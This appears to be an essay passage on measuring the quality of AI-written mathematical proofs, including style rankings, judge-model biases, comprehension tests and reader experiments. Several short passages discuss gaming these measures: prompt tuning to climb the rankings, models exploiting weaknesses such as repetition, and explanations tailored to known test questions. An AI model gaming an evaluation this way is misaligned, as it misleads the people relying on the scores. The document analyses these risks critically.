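The second proof is better on computational ease, since the reader has to check one factorisation instead of six cubes, but it is worse on conciseness. The first proof has 20 English words, not counting symbols, and nothing obvious to cut, so its ratio is 1. The second has 44, of which 17 can be cut: the opening sentence, "Notice that" and "as we wanted to show". Its ratio is 44/27, or about 1.6, but would also be 1 without those 17 words.

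The second proof is more useful in a way that neither measure records. It shows where the 6 comes from, and a reader can extend it to four consecutive numbers, whose product is always a multiple of 24. Someone who had read only the first proof would probably start checking 24 remainders.

### Accuracy and style

Petrov and colleagues rated 13 main models, seven of which appear below.

| Model | Accuracy | Conciseness | Computational ease | Cognitive simplicity | Diversity | Adaptivity |
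|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.4% | 1944 | 1609 | 1256 | 1135 | 1619 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 1295 | 1566 | 1338 | 1236 | 1484 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.0% | 1973 | 1636 | 1306 | 1246 | 1431 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.7% | 165 | 1027 | 1169 | 1287 | 1264 |
| GLM-5 | 49.1% | 850 | 829 | 1182 | 1132 | 1139 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.9% | 1144 | 988 | 1266 | 1311 | 1049 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 29.3% | 1051 | 1414 | 1215 | 1175 | 1011 |

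On every measure except diversity, first place goes to one of the three most accurate models. Among the other models, accuracy is a weak predictor of style. Qwen3.5 was the least accurate of the 13 models but came fourth for computational ease, partly because it avoided brute-force calculation in geometry. The rank correlation with accuracy is between 0.2 and 0.4 for every measure except adaptivity, where it is 0.89.

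Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs were on average 3.5 times as long as they needed to be. They often restated the goal at the start and the result at the end. The prompt may have contributed to the length, since it instructed every model to explain each step carefully and not skip any computation.

Adaptivity comes closest to testing the system's own understanding because, according to Hills, someone who understands an argument can do more than repeat it. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the problem by the requested method in 90.8% of attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 52.1%. But a wrong proof counts as a failure even if it uses the requested method, so adaptivity also adds the least information beyond accuracy.

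The researchers then asked 11 of the models to change their style. A strong prompt for brevity raised conciseness by a median of 1,114 points and lowered accuracy by a median of 10.9 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 31.7 percentage points. A milder prompt achieved more than half the gain in conciseness with half the loss in accuracy. Asking for less calculation or for more standard methods lowered accuracy by only about two points.

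When models shortened their proofs, they often left out steps that needed an argument. But some of the lost accuracy may come from the test itself, because the stronger prompt dropped the usual instruction not to skip computations, while proofs that skipped long computations still failed the completeness check.

### Why insight has no rating

ProofRank does not rate proofs for insight. Petrov and colleagues asked people to judge insight and elegance, but used neither in the rankings. Their instructions describe an insightful proof as one that shows a deeper structure, makes clear why the argument works and gives the reader a lesson to use elsewhere. The judges, three team members and one outsider with olympiad experience, compared pairs of proofs.

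Two people who chose the same proof, or both called a tie, scored 100% for agreement. If only one of them called a tie, they scored 50%. Two people who guessed would therefore score at least 50% on average.

| | Agreement between people | Agreement between the automatic method and people |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 58% | 60% |
| Computational ease | 85% | 82% |
| Cognitive simplicity | 81% | 85% |
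| Insightfulness | 85% | not reported |
| Elegance | 83% | not reported |

Judges agreed about insight as often as about any other quality, and much more often than about conciseness, which sounds more objective. Disagreement therefore can't be the main reason that insight is hard to score. But only 62 pairs of proofs had two judges, and all the judges had a strong mathematical background. Students might choose differently. The judges also only chose the more insightful proof in each pair. When the team tried rating proofs from 0 to 5, the results were too noisy to use.

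A program would also need to measure some feature of the text, and the obvious features can be misleading. One problem asks how many rooks fit on a 2025-by-2025 board if no rook may attack four others. A rook attacks the nearest rook in each direction, so every rook must have at least one direction with no rook in it. If a rook away from the edge has none to its left, for example, the border square at the left end of its row is empty. Each inner rook can be matched in this way with a different empty border square, so the total number of rooks can't exceed the number of border squares, 8,096.

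In its proof, another model counted the rooks at the ends of rows and columns and corrected for the ones it had counted twice. Both judges thought the border-square proof was wordier but more elegant and insightful. For a different pair of proofs of the same result, two judges disagreed about which was conceptually simpler. One proof used careful formal definitions and the other used an abstract count, and which is harder depends on what the reader is used to.

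### Grading the most confident reasoning

Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, graded the reasoning that models write on the way to an answer. They ran nine small open-weight models on six benchmarks, including GSM8K, with 16 attempts at each problem. The score then takes three steps:

1. As a model writes, it gives each fragment of text a probability. An attempt's confidence is the average of the lowest tenth of these probabilities.
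2. For each model and benchmark, the researchers keep the most confident 10% of attempts, because systems that choose among many attempts often choose by confidence.
3. GPT-4o-mini rates a sample of 50 of these from 1 to 5 on faithfulness (no contradictions or unjustified leaps), coherence, utility (whether each step helps) and factuality. Subtracting 1 from each rating, dividing by 4 and averaging gives a score, reported out of 100.

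In one attempt, a model had to add 11 to the greatest common factor of 6,432 and 132. It listed some factors and settled on 4, then tried another method and got 12. It wrote that it was confused, repeated the calculation twice more and gave the correct answer, 23. Final-answer scoring would give this attempt full marks, but GPT-4o-mini gave it 2 on every criterion, which comes to 25 out of 100.

On MATH500, a set of competition problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B were both 63.6% accurate, but their filtered scores were 94.0 and 77.5, respectively. Averages over all six benchmarks help explain such gaps.

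| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy of the most confident 10% | Reasoning score, most confident 10% | Reasoning score, most confident 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.5% | 64.5% | 68.1 | 67.5 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 68.9% | 79.3% | 69.7 | 81.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 68.2% | 77.1% | 88.5 | 85.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 56.4% | 49.8% | 73.8 | 76.9 |

Unlike ProofRank, this score includes attempts with wrong answers. Qwen2.5-Math's confident attempts were wrong about half the time, so the gap on MATH500 may partly reflect ordinary mistakes. Phi-4-Reasoning is a better example of a gap that wrong answers don't explain, because its confident attempts were right slightly more often than DeepSeek's, yet it scored 18.8 points lower. It often kept repeating itself after solving a problem, which raised its measured confidence because repetitive text is easy to predict. Among the most confident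 half of attempts, the gap shrinks to 4.2 points. The filtered score therefore reflects a real fault in Phi's confident answers, but it isn't clear evidence that Phi understood the problems less well.

GPT-4o-mini's ratings were within one point of a human's 78% of the time, but two people choosing numbers from 1 to 5 at random would be that close 52% of the time. The rank correlation of 0.73 is better evidence that the ratings track human judgement. All nine models are far behind current ones. The method as described also needs probabilities that companies may not publish, though Pathak and colleagues got fairly similar rankings when they measured confidence by the agreement among a model's answers.

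### What a judge model rewards

A judge model may reward style instead of substance. Petrov and colleagues cite evidence that such judges can favour the first answer, longer answers and their own writing. ProofRank randomises the order of the proofs and corrects for any remaining preference for the first one. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, is also one of the ranked models, but its proofs came near the bottom for cognitive simplicity, so it doesn't seem to favour itself there.

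In one case, two people judged two nearly identical geometry proofs a tie, while GPT-OSS-120B rated one as more demanding to read, probably because that proof set out its calculations at greater length in numbered steps. The researchers reply that each rating combines hundreds of judgements, so small errors average out. This is true of random errors, but if a judge consistently marks proofs down for numbered steps, averaging keeps that bias and makes it look like a reliable result.

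Pathak and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may favour reasoning that is easy for it to read. Their score predicted when choosing a model's most confident attempt gives better reasoning than choosing at random, with a correlation of 0.49. The correlation was 0.37 when a model from another company judged the outcome, and the score still had some predictive value after they controlled for length, vocabulary and repetition. These checks make it unlikely that the score measures only one judge's preferences, although the two judges could have preferences in common.

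Developers can also target a published score. The brevity experiment shows that a developer could easily climb ProofRank's conciseness ranking by changing the prompt. The rankings mostly held when every model received the same instruction, but a developer who tuned only its own model would still gain. Petrov and colleagues have a better answer, which is to use the ratings to match a model to a reader. They say adaptivity is the only rating where one end of the scale is clearly better, since a beginner may need the extra words that annoy an expert.

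Pathak and colleagues argue that models have no incentive to exploit weaknesses such as repetition, because the score is for evaluation. But they also suggest that developers might one day train models on the score, which would create that incentive.

### Proving Euclid again

Researchers can compare some aspects of style without a judge, for example by counting what each proof cites. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (November 2026) had three models reprove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, Claude Opus 4.6 three times and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. For each proposition, a fresh copy of the model received the statement and a list of the definitions, postulates, common notions and earlier propositions it could use, but not Euclid's proof. It had to list everything it used, and the researchers compared that list with the references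 in Thomas Heath's English translation.

The similarity of two proofs is the number of items both cite divided by the number at least one cites. It averaged 0.68 between Opus's runs and 0.37 between Opus and Heath. The 0.68 compares Opus only with itself, so it can't establish that AI models share a style, but the other two models' proofs also tended to be more similar to Opus's than to Heath's.

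About 40% of Opus's citations were to definitions, postulates and common notions, compared with 13% of Heath's. Fable's share was about the same as Opus's, and Astra's was 47.5%. Li and colleagues call this "building from the ground up". Telling Astra to prefer established propositions made almost no difference.

Some of the gap probably arises because the models had to list every item they used, while Heath's text often leaves obvious postulates unstated. In about 68% of cases, Opus's proof followed the same path as Euclid's at a different level of detail, and it took a different path in only 27%. But even when the researchers counted only citations of other propositions, the models cited propositions from further back in the book than Euclid did. In the proofs that took a different path, nearly half of the items that only Opus cited underlay the results Euclid cited, so Opus was often redoing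 work it could have avoided by citing a later theorem.

Proposition 18 of Book V is, in modern terms, the claim that if *a*/*b* = *c*/*d*, then (*a* + *b*)/*b* = (*c* + *d*)/*d*. Euclid proves it by contradiction from three earlier theorems. The AI proof checks the definition of equal ratios directly, so the two proofs have no citations in common.

Li and colleagues expect proofs built this way to be harder to read, because readers must follow more steps and more links between them. They didn't test this on readers, and their human baseline is a single ancient book. A beginner might well prefer the direct check for Proposition 18.

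### Short proofs that explain little

Citing a known theorem makes a proof shorter but not always clearer. By Fermat's little theorem, *n*^*p* − *n* is a multiple of *p* whenever *p* is prime. So *n*³ − *n* is a multiple of 3, and it is even because *n*³ and *n* are both odd or both even. This third proof has hardly any calculation and nothing to cut, so it would do well on both measures above. But a reader who doesn't know why Fermat's theorem is true won't see why *n*³ − *n* is a multiple of 3. The same can happen with a much longer proof, such as the compact Lean version of the Riemann proof.

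The proof might score lower on cognitive simplicity because it uses the theorem, but a number theorist could find it the easiest of the three. Petrov and colleagues suggest repeating their comparisons separately with school students, undergraduates, teachers, competition coaches and research mathematicians to see whether the groups rank the models differently.

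## Motivated explanations and tests of what readers learn

Rankings of proofs would show which proofs readers liked, not what they had learned, even if every group of readers ranked the same proofs. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, wants mathematicians to reward the learning more directly. In *If math is more than proof, we need to better celebrate the rest of it* (2026), published a week after the Fields medallists' declaration, he proposed giving academic credit for new "motivated explanations", much as mathematicians get credit for new proofs. These explanations mainly answer the question "how would you think of that?" They need not be popular science, and some would make sense only to experts.

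| | Proof | Motivated explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Usually come at the start | Come in once the reader has seen the problem they solve |
| False starts | Every statement must be correct | Can start from a natural idea that is wrong, then fix it |
| What it explains | Why the theorem is true | Also why the theorem is worth stating and how people use it |

Sanderson likes what the physicist Michael Nielsen calls discovery fiction, a story in which someone starts with a simple but wrong solution, finds where it fails, fixes it, and then runs into the next problem.

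### Where the extra 1 comes from

Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is a good test case. Suppose a finite list contains every prime. Multiply all the primes on the list and add 1. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so none of them divides it. But every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, so the list is missing a prime.

Sanderson's test is to ask, for each new idea, whether it is clear where the idea comes from. Here the new idea is to multiply the primes on the list and add 1, and there is no reason in the proof for trying that. A motivated explanation could go like this. To find a missing prime, we want a number that no prime on the list divides. If the list is 2, 3 and 5, their product, 30, is the worst choice, because all three divide it. But multiples of 2 are two apart, multiples of 3 are three apart and multiples of 5 are five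 apart, so the numbers right next to 30 can't be multiples of any of them. That suggests trying 31. It also shows that 29 would work, which a reader of the original proof might not notice.

The explanation is longer than the proof and includes a failed attempt, which ProofRank's conciseness measure might well count as padding.

*Motivated proofs* (2020) gives a more exact definition, in which a proof is motivated, relative to a given context, if a reader with access to that context can identify what each step is for and where it could reasonably have come from. Most readers of Euclid's proof can see that the 1 is there to produce the remainder, so the proof meets the first half of the definition. Some readers may not see where the idea of adding 1 could have come from, but somebody who has seen the same trick in another proof may find it obvious.

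Sanderson admits that "there will never be Lean for motivated explanations". He chose "motivated" over "lucid" because he thinks people can more easily check whether an explanation is motivated, by going through its ideas one at a time. This seems right, but he offers no evidence about how often two readers would agree.

He also gives an example of how little credit such work now gets. Gowers spent about half his working time for five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, in which experts introduce their fields, and has said that winning a Fields Medal made him feel freer to do such work. According to Alonso (2026), a Spanish review of the essay, Sanderson would like mathematicians to take open problems of exposition as seriously as other open problems, and hiring committees to value good textbooks.

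### Seven kinds of question

Going through an explanation idea by idea is still a way of judging the text. Researchers in mathematics education have developed tests for the reader. Mejia-Ramos, Fuller and colleagues (2012), in *An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics*, argue that students understand a proof partly through its individual statements and partly through its overall ideas, its methods and its relation to examples. The University of Edinburgh's *Proof comprehension questions* (2021) lists the seven kinds of question in their model. Here is one of each kind for Euclid's proof:

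| What the question tests | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Meaning of terms | What is a prime number, and is 1 prime? |
| Logical status of statements | Does the proof show that the list contains every prime, or assume it? |
| Justification of claims | Why does no prime on the list divide the new number? |
| Summary of the main idea | Describe the proof in one sentence without symbols. |
| Structure | Which part of the proof shows that the new number has a prime factor, and which shows that this factor is not on the list? |
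| Transfer to another context | Would the proof still work if you subtracted 1 from the product of 2, 3 and 5? |
| Examples | If the list is 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, is the new number prime? |

The last question tests for the common misunderstanding that the new number must be prime. The new number is 30,031, which is 59 × 509. The proof requires only that it have a prime factor missing from the list.

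To score an AI proof with such a test, a researcher could divide suitable readers at random into groups. One group would read the AI proof, another a human proof, and a third only the theorem. All three would then answer the same questions without the text. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, define the effect of an explanation in a similar way:

effect = average score with the explanation − average score without it.

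If readers of the AI proof got 60% of the questions right, readers of the human proof 75%, and the control group 20%, the AI proof would have raised scores by 40 points and the human proof by 55. The kinds of question readers get right also matter, because readers of the First Proof solution that had lost its "conceptual underpinnings" might be able to justify every step but not use the argument anywhere else.

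The questions also have to be fair to both proofs. Someone who bases them on the human proof will tend to ask about its steps, which the AI proof may not contain. Questions about new examples or related theorems mostly avoid this.

### A motivated proof that did not help much

Good explanations don't always lead to good test scores. *Comprehending Structured Proofs* (Fuller, Weber and colleagues, 2014) tested ordinary and restructured versions of two proofs on 300 advanced mathematics students from leading American departments. One of the proofs shows that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, as 3, 7 and 11 do.

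Like Euclid's proof, it starts from a supposedly complete list of primes and builds a number with a prime factor missing from the list. To build the number, leave out 3, multiply the other primes on the list by each other and by 4, and then add 3. The ordinary version only states this recipe, while the restructured version explains how somebody might arrive at it. Suppose the list is 3 and 7. Following Euclid gives 4 × 3 × 7 + 1 = 85, but its prime factors, 5 and 17, both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Adding 3 instead of 1 gives 87 = 3 × 29, but 3 is already on the list and 29 also leaves a remainder of 1. Leaving 3 out of the product fixes this, since 4 × 7 + 3 = 31 is a new prime that leaves a remainder of 3.

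This is very close to what Sanderson recommends. The 98 students who read this proof got the following results:

| Question | Ordinary version | Restructured version |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better summary | 67% | 74% |
| Say how one claim is used in the proof | 54% | 40% |
| Adapt the recipe to primes that leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 6 | 45% | 38% |
| Recognise the main steps in a numerical example | 91% | 63% |

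Only the last difference was statistically significant. For the other proof, which used calculus, the restructured version significantly improved only students' choice of summary, from 63% to 76%.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of motivation, because the restructured version also split the proof into levels, with the outline first and the details later. Students, who had no practice with this format, complained in interviews that it made the proof jump around. The results show that asking readers whether they understand is a poor substitute for testing them. About half of those who read the proof about primes gave themselves the top rating for understanding, whichever version they had read.

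### The Explorable Proofs experiment

A more recent experiment had better results. In *Explorable Proofs*, Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues (2026) built a tool that lets readers try out a written proof on specific numbers. An AI model first writes a Lean version of the proof, and the software links each step to the corresponding sentence. When the reader picks a number with a slider, the software runs the Lean proof on it and shows every step worked out. Readers can also click on a statement to see which earlier steps it depends on.

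One of the theorems is that *x*² − 1 is never prime when *x* is a whole number above 2. The proof factorises it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1) and shows that both factors are greater than 1. If the reader moves the slider to 2, *x*² − 1 becomes 3, which is prime, and the tool marks the step that fails because *x* − 1 is now only 1.

Sixteen computer science undergraduates took part, nearly all of whom had taken a course on proofs. Each spent 15 minutes studying two related theorems with the tool, and 15 minutes studying a different pair with the written proofs and Google's Gemini chatbot. Half used the tool first. They then answered, from memory, questions based on the model by Mejia-Ramos and colleagues. The graders didn't know which study method the student had used for each answer.

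For the first question, students described a proof in their own words, and an instructor compared the descriptions in pairs. This method, also used in *Comparative Judgment and Proof* (Davies, 2020), follows earlier work on student summaries. The instructor preferred the descriptions students wrote after using the explorable proofs in 77.5% of comparisons for one pair of theorems and 90% for the other. On the other four questions, students averaged 2.59 points out of 3 with the explorable proofs and 1.67 with the chatbot.

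The answers about one theorem show what the difference in points can mean. The theorem says that *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)(*n* + 3) + 1 is always a perfect square. The proof multiplies the outer numbers to get *p* = *n*² + 3*n* and the inner numbers to get *p* + 2, and then uses

*p*(*p* + 2) + 1 = (*p* + 1)².

If the four numbers are 4 apart instead of 1, the two products differ by 32, so you have to add 16² = 256 to get a square. A student who had used the tool wrote that changing the spacing means adjusting the added constant. A student who had used the chatbot saw that the difference between the products mattered, but still added 1. Each student had the median score for their condition.

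The tool made no difference to how well students ordered the steps of a proof. They ordered 93% of pairs of steps correctly with the tool and 95% with the chatbot. The tool therefore seems to have improved their understanding of why the steps worked rather than their memory of the sequence.

The experiment had only sixteen students, and the proofs were short and algebraic. The questions also suited the tool, since a question such as why a theorem fails at *x* = 2 is about something the slider displays. The chatbot could answer such questions too, but students asked it only 2.8 questions on average, while they tried 10.8 examples with the tool. Any software that made examples this easy to try might have worked as well. No group studied the proofs without software. The students also took no later test, so the experiment can't show how much they would remember or whether they could write a similar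 proof themselves.

The instructor's preferences may also partly reflect style. In one comparison, the instructor chose an answer full of algebra over one that described the same argument in words, because students must learn to write precisely. The scores on the other four questions are therefore better evidence of understanding.

### Learning from AI and from people

Explorable Proofs compares two ways of reading the same written proof, so it doesn't show whether people learn more from AI explanations or human ones. Ai and colleagues compared these directly, using explanations of a strategy rather than a theorem. Participants had to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best test rules out about half of the possible faults, whatever its result. Participants then tried the same strategy on blocked water pipes and on finding a number in an ordered list.

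Of the 144 people in the analysis, 62 read explanations written by AI models, 42 read short explanations by experts, and 40 got only feedback on their practice answers. The three groups did about equally well. Among the 56 people who had done best on their first attempt, the expert explanations helped with the circuits but the AI ones didn't. This is weak evidence, because the researchers found it by splitting the participants into subgroups and it only just reached statistical significance.

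Three AI judges rated the AI explanations above handwritten ones from two earlier studies, even though people had learned from the handwritten ones. The judges praised longer and more detailed explanations, while the experts in the new experiment explained only the rule that people needed. The AI explanations came from DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old, and newer models may explain better. But the mismatch between the judges' ratings and what people learned is a good reason to test people before trusting a model's rating of an explanation.

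Other evidence is more favourable to AI. *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which hints from ChatGPT improved mathematics skills about as much as help written by human tutors. But helping somebody through an exercise is easier than explaining a new proof, and none of these studies compares an AI proof with a human proof of the same theorem.

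A teacher could compare the AI versions of Euclid's *Elements* with the original by giving each to half a class and testing whether the AI version is harder to follow, as Li and colleagues predict. They also suggest that readers may find AI proofs easier to follow once they know that these proofs tend to build from the foundations, so the test would be worth repeating after some practice.

### Scarce readers

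Testing readers takes a lot of work. An American research project described by Grantome had three phases and aimed to produce validated tests for three proofs, all from an introductory course. By comparison, OpenAI released 372 results in one day. For a research proof, both the test writers and the readers would have to be specialists. There may be only a few dozen suitable people in the world, and once they have read one proof of a theorem, they can't be fresh readers of another. A full test is therefore realistic only for a small sample of AI proofs or for a few very important ones.

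A score also depends on who the readers are. Glickenstein (2026), in *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI*, describes a study in which professors stopped to check their understanding and made up examples more often than students did as they read. The same person can read like an expert in one field and a beginner in another. So a low score may reflect the readers' habits rather than a bad proof. Randomly assigning readers to two proofs makes the comparison fair, but the result applies only to that kind of reader. A proof that teaches specialists well could be useless to doctoral students, and averaging the two groups' scores would hide the difference.

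### Proofs that are too easy to read

If researchers could measure the quality of explanations cheaply, AI companies would probably start optimising for it, as they did with solved problems. Tao (2026) argues in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that this could also go wrong, because a proof can be so polished that the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. Human authors often leave traces of what gave them trouble, such as an apology, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation. Tao calls these traces natural friction and thinks they help readers see where to slow down. Typos and poor organisation are artificial friction, which helps nobody. An AI system that rewrites a paper may remove both kinds.

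Tao's example is a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, which he covered in frustrated notes when he was young. By struggling through such papers, he learned how Bourgain thought, and he later looked forward to reading them. But Tao is an exceptionally good reader, and others may have given up on the same papers without benefiting from their difficulty.

Still, Tao's argument has some support from other mathematicians. In interviews with Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, mathematicians mentioned two kinds of understanding that the research literature had not discussed: recognising where a proof becomes difficult, and recognising why the obvious approach fails. Natural friction helps with the first, and the false starts that Sanderson recommends help with the second. Tests could ask readers about both, so that a proof that was pleasant to read would score lower if readers couldn't say which step was hard.

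Over-optimisation is a bigger danger for ratings of how clear a proof seems than for tests of what readers can do. But a company that knew the test questions could write explanations that prepare readers for those and little else. Using new questions would help, and so would retesting readers some weeks later, when an explanation that only felt clear should have less effect.

Kambhamettu and colleagues tried to make a similar distinction in their tool, which does the arithmetic but leaves the reader to work out why each step is necessary. They concede that for a beginner, doing the arithmetic may be part of learning. So which friction is useful also depends on the reader.

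### What readers' scores say about the system

A system can write a text that teaches readers something the system doesn't understand, much as the random program happened to draw the layered square. For example, a model could reproduce a textbook's explanation of Euclid's proof almost word for word, and its readers would get high scores on a test of what they learned.

A motivated explanation is a story about how somebody could have found an idea. Nielsen calls it fiction because it need not describe how anybody did find the idea. This does readers no harm, but a model's convincing account of how one might discover its proof doesn't show whether the model found the proof that way or how many other approaches it tried first.

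A tester can learn about the system by asking it the comprehension questions. Questions about Euclid's proof would be too familiar, but a specialist could write new ones about a proof the system has just produced. The most useful questions would ask the system to adapt the argument or say which step fails when an assumption changes, because a model can summarize an idea correctly and still misuse it.

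Tao also proposes that human authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. This test would ensure that at least one person understood each published proof, but it wouldn't show whether the model understood it.

Better training could make it even harder to connect the two kinds of evidence. Gowers leads a project to build a database of motivated proofs, and the University of Cambridge's *Towards a database of motivated proofs* gives two reasons for it: proofs full of unexplained definitions and lemmas are a problem for people who want to learn how to do research, and for AI systems that train on them. In March 2026, the website where people will enter the proofs was working but still very preliminary (Gowers, 2026). Models that learn from such a collection may get better at finding proofs and explaining them. Or they may learn only what a motivated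 explanation sounds like, and we would have to test them on new problems to tell the difference.
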